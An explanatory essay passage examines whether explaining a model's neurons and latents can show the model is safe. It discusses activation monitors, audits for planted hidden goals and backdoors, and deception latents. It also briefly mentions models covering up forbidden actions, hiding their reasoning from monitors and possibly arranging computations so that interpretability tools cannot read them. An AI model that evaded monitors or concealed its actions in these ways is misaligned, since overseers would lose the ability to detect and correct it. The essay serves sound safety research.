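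DeepMind's account stresses what SAEs had failed to deliver, while Lindsey begins with the growing need to understand why models act as they do. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. NLAs take too much compute to run on every token during training, so tools that need less, such as probes, would probably do the routine monitoring, and NLAs would be reserved for the cases those tools flag.

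## Whether explaining a model's parts shows that it is safe

A probe can flag one dangerous state even if nobody understands the rest of the model. Calling a model safe is a much larger claim, because it covers everything the model might do. Some estimates now put the share of readable neurons above 90%, so people may want to use explanation as a proxy for safety. They could trust a model more if a large share of it has good explanations, or they could take an AI system's high score at explaining other models as a sign that AI can check AI.

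These are different measurements. A dangerous model could be easy to explain, and an excellent explainer could miss the one part that matters.

### From a high share to a safe model

Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, hopes that looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Anyone who concludes that a model is safe because most of its parts have explanations relies on five premises:

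1. Most of the model's parts have good explanations.
2. The explained parts cover the behaviour that matters.
3. The explanations are true of what the parts do.
4. They still hold in rare situations.
5. Knowing the parts lets someone predict the whole.

Interpretability can be useful even if some of these are false, but the conclusion that the model is safe needs all five.

### What counts as a part

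The best support for the claim that most parts have good explanations comes from the 2026 work on neurons. The number of neurons in a model is also known. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000, so "90% of them" has a definite meaning. Nobody knows the total for SAE latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and they expected that finding the rest with their methods would take more compute than training the model did.

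Explaining a model's neurons leaves out about a third of a standard transformer's weights, which lie outside the MLP layers, mostly in attention. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Someone who could explain 97% of the neurons and none of the attention heads would have covered at most about 65% of the weights.

The percentage of a model's parts that have been explained also gives every part equal weight. Explaining a neuron that fires on full stops raises the percentage as much as explaining one that affects whether the model refuses a request.

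### The few parts that nobody can explain

Explaining one behaviour may not require explaining the whole model. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for a grammatical choice, few enough for a team to study one by one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) describes models as having some clean structure plus a huge, messy tail of odd heuristics and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but is uncertain about this.

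**Illustration 1.** Suppose people understand 97% of a model's neurons, and some behaviour uses 200 of them. If each neuron has the same 3% chance of being one that nobody understands, independently of the others, then

expected number not understood = 200 × 0.03 = 6

chance that all 200 are understood = 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

For a 95% chance that all 200 are understood, people would have to understand about 99.97% of the neurons.

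Independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, 3% of behaviours might use only neurons that nobody understands, while the other 97% use none of them. The average would still be 6 such neurons per behaviour, but 97% of behaviours would be completely explained. How reassuring this is depends on which behaviours are in the 3%. Rare behaviours seem most likely to be, because researchers have few examples to help them work out what the neurons do, and many dangerous behaviours are rare.

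Whether six unexplained neurons out of 200 matter depends on what they do. If all 200 contribute equally, the six account for 3% of the effect. But if one of the six detects the trigger for a backdoor, an auditor could have a correct explanation of the other 194 and still miss the backdoor.

The most active parts of a model also may not be the ones that most affect its output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated each active latent in turn. The five latents with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. But the California latent was only the 97th most active across the prompt, and the Lakers latent was 70th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

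The researchers call this a somewhat cherry-picked example, but it suggests that an auditor should rank parts by their effect rather than by how strongly they fire. The auditor has to choose a behaviour on which to measure that effect, so this ranking works much better for known dangers than for ones nobody has thought of.

### Explanations that are true and explanations that merely fit

The most convincing evidence for an explanation of a model's part is that changing the part has the predicted effect. Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent that fired on security vulnerabilities in code. The model normally completed a short C program correctly, but when Templeton and colleagues set the latent to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote code that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security bug. The description of the latent was based on what made it fire, so its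 effect on the output was a real test of the description.

However, the model never reaches five times the maximum on its own. The experiment shows what the direction can do when someone amplifies it that much, but the latent might do something else, or very little, at normal strength.

Explanation scores are weaker evidence than interventions, since Heap and colleagues got similar ones for trained and random transformers.

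An explanation may predict every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model produces those outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The faithfulness score for Arora and colleagues' circuits measures behavioural faithfulness.

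An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks numbers down into waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. An explanation that the model adds the numbers and subtracts the full turns would have predicted its answers but been wrong about its method.

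If two methods agree on every possible input, the difference between them doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. But researchers can only check a sample of inputs, and methods that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs.

### Rare situations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of data, so an explanation can be faithful on encyclopedia articles but not on jailbreaks. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They point out that this works only if the analysis holds on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

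"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave two reasons for optimism. First, its dictionaries were trained only on text, yet many latents also fired on matching images. Second, latents often responded to both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete examples of it. For example, a latent for software backdoors also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. These pictures are very different from the training text, but someone who had read only the latent's description could have understood afterwards why it fired on them, even if they might not have predicted it.

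Other descriptions fail when the setting changes. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. "Fish" would be an excellent description of a unit that detects those fingers in fishing photographs, but it would be useless for underwater photographs, which show fish without anglers.

For that reason, testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used for its neuron results, and proposed testing the explanations on five unusual kinds:

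- sequences with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch tokens", which are strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post also proposes testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Finding a neuron that fires on requests for malware adds little if anyone can see that the request is for malware. The post reports no experiments of its own, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the explanations fail.

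**Illustration 2.** Suppose testers check a set of explanations on 10,000 randomly chosen texts and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures in the test is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion texts. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion texts without a failure.

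Not every failure of an explanation would be harmful. But the calculation is also valid only if the sample resembles the texts the model will process in use. If the explanations fail only on jailbreaks and the sample contains none, a larger sample of the same kind won't reveal the failures. People who write jailbreaks also look for inputs that make the model behave badly, so those inputs will turn up more often than they would by chance.

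### From the parts to the whole

One reader of Nanda's essay proposed a way to make nearly complete understanding sufficient. Someone who understands 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit. The safety of what runs would then not depend on the unexplained part.

Others in the discussion agreed in principle but thought it was far off. One wrote that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Arora and colleagues have since done much better on subject-verb agreement, but they identified the neurons without explaining them all. Another participant worried that the 99.9% would include a long tail of heuristics, and that nobody knows what might result from combining many things that each make sense.

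In one respect, researchers already know all of a model's parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers have every weight, can measure every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet don't understand the system. Descriptions of neurons should help more than lists of weights because they are closer to human concepts, but they leave out the numbers that determine how each neuron combines with others.

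Suppose one neuron fires at strength 4 on questions about poisons, and another fires at strength 3 when the user claims to be a toxicologist. The model refuses if the first activation minus *w* times the second is above zero. If *w* = 1, the result is 1 and the model refuses. If *w* = 1.5, the result is −0.5 and the model answers. These descriptions of when each neuron fires are perfectly accurate in both cases, but someone who had only the descriptions couldn't tell whether the model would help a poisoner who lied about their job.

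This is harder for large models, which have millions of neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that even if teams of people interpreted every neuron, nobody could understand the model as a whole without some further way to organise or summarise what they found.

Latents for concepts related to danger are especially easy to misread. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, for hiding one's strength and for treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates until they are strong enough to betray the others. In their original report, they warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on many stories of betrayal needs some representation of betrayal to predict how those stories continue, so a latent for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone.

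Seeing a latent for a dangerous concept fire does not show that a model is dangerous. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how it felt, one of the active latents represented AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They suggested that the reason could be harmless, since a model might use the concept of dangerous AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. They concluded that researchers need to study when such latents fire and which circuits they belong to.

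Inferring honesty from an inactive deception latent would be just as wrong, because the model might deceive using directions that the dictionary lacks. Some harmful behaviour may not involve any concept of harm. Another reader of Nanda's essay pointed out that a system could hurt people while pursuing an ordinary goal, without any hostility for an auditor to find.

### When readability becomes the target

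So far, the model has had no reason to look more readable than it is. *Softmax Linear Units* shows what can happen when researchers design a model to have readable neurons. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinearity with one called SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1. The largest inputs get by far the largest shares, so a strong neuron suppresses weaker ones. A feature that uses one neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. This should make the network more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

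SoLU seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models then performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer norm, a standard operation that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. An invented layer of four neurons shows what the layer norm does:

| | Inputs | After SoLU | After layer norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
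| Feature on one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Feature spread over two | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature's activations are about a tenth as large as the other feature's. The layer norm then rescales the two vectors to the same length. A person who inspected the neurons before the layer norm would probably ignore the spread-out feature, although later layers receive it at full strength.

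Elhage and colleagues tested how interpretable neurons were in models of five sizes, up to 50 billion parameters. For each size, raters judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one without knowing which was which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In the four smaller sizes, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest size, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance. The SoLU models predicted text as well as the ordinary ones.

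The new design scored much higher on readability with almost no loss in performance, but the raters had looked only at strong activations before the layer norm. One researcher then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were on unrelated text after the layer norm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. The performance results are consistent with it, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the layer norm could restore them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that small activations carried important features, which might be even harder to find there than in an ordinary model.

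They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once someone optimises for strong activations with a single meaning.

This would become a direct objection to the 2026 neuron results if developers chose architectures or training methods by the share of neurons that pass an audit of strong firings. But nobody is known to have trained those models to score well on readability. Nanda raises the more worrying possibility that a capable model could learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them.

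### What a better explainer's score shows

An AI system's score at explaining models measures the explainer. If a new system scores higher than its predecessor on the same neurons with the same judge, it is better at that task. This is useful because no team could read hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Nanda expects that applying interpretability to large models will take a lot of work by language models, and he counts their mistakes as another source of error.

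The new system's advantage may not extend to the neurons that matter for safety. An explainer can raise its average score by improving on common, easy neurons without improving on rare ones. The ranking may also depend on the scoring method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five new scoring methods, and an explainer could do well on one and badly on another. If a language model judges the descriptions, some of the gain may come from writing descriptions that this model tends to score highly.

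An explainer may also score highly because it is good at finding patterns in text, even if it doesn't understand how a network computes. Comparing its scores on trained and random networks would help distinguish that skill from understanding.

In OpenAI's 2023 project, explanation scores rose when the explainer model was more capable but fell when the model being explained was larger. A higher score on an old model therefore doesn't show whether explainers are improving fast enough to explain new ones.

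A high average score also doesn't show that the explainer is trustworthy. If the explainer gave misleading descriptions of six neurons out of 459,000, its average score would fall by at most 0.000013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop would be too small to notice, even if those six neurons were the ones that mattered. Audits of models with planted flaws are a more relevant test, because the explainer has to find something that someone hid.

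### Finding problems without ruling them out

Many researchers, once including Nanda, thought interpretability was the most promising route to reliable safeguards. They argued that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda replies in an essay that this argument compares the known flaws of behavioural tests with an idealised version of interpretability. Current tools miss things, nobody has a complete account of a model's workings to check them against, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception circuit. Nanda doubts that either approach will be highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, where "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

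The essay still defends the work, because finding a problem is much easier than ruling one out. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model deceives people. An auditor looking for such a case needs only one useful lead, which they can then check by other means. They don't need explanations of most parts, or explanations that hold everywhere.

In one small example, Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It replied that it had, although a transformer can't delete a word that is still in its input. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum, the model's answer included the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget. They had explained only a small part of the model and wouldn't have predicted that this latent would be involved. But they already knew that the model's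 original claim was false, which made this easier than discovering an unknown deception.

A weak method can also strengthen a set of safeguards if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses half. If the errors are independent, only 5% get past both. If the internal check catches only models that the behavioural tests would have caught anyway, 10% still get past. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one layer among several.

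People may mistake a clean audit for proof of safety. In the previous section's experiment, agents with an NLA found the planted goal at most 15% of the time. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds such goals 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A positive result would show that the model has a hidden goal, but a negative result would lower the probability only from 10% to 8.6%. If the method found 97% of hidden goals, a negative result would lower the probability to 0.3%, but confirming the 97% rate would require testing the method on many models with hidden goals like the one the auditor fears.
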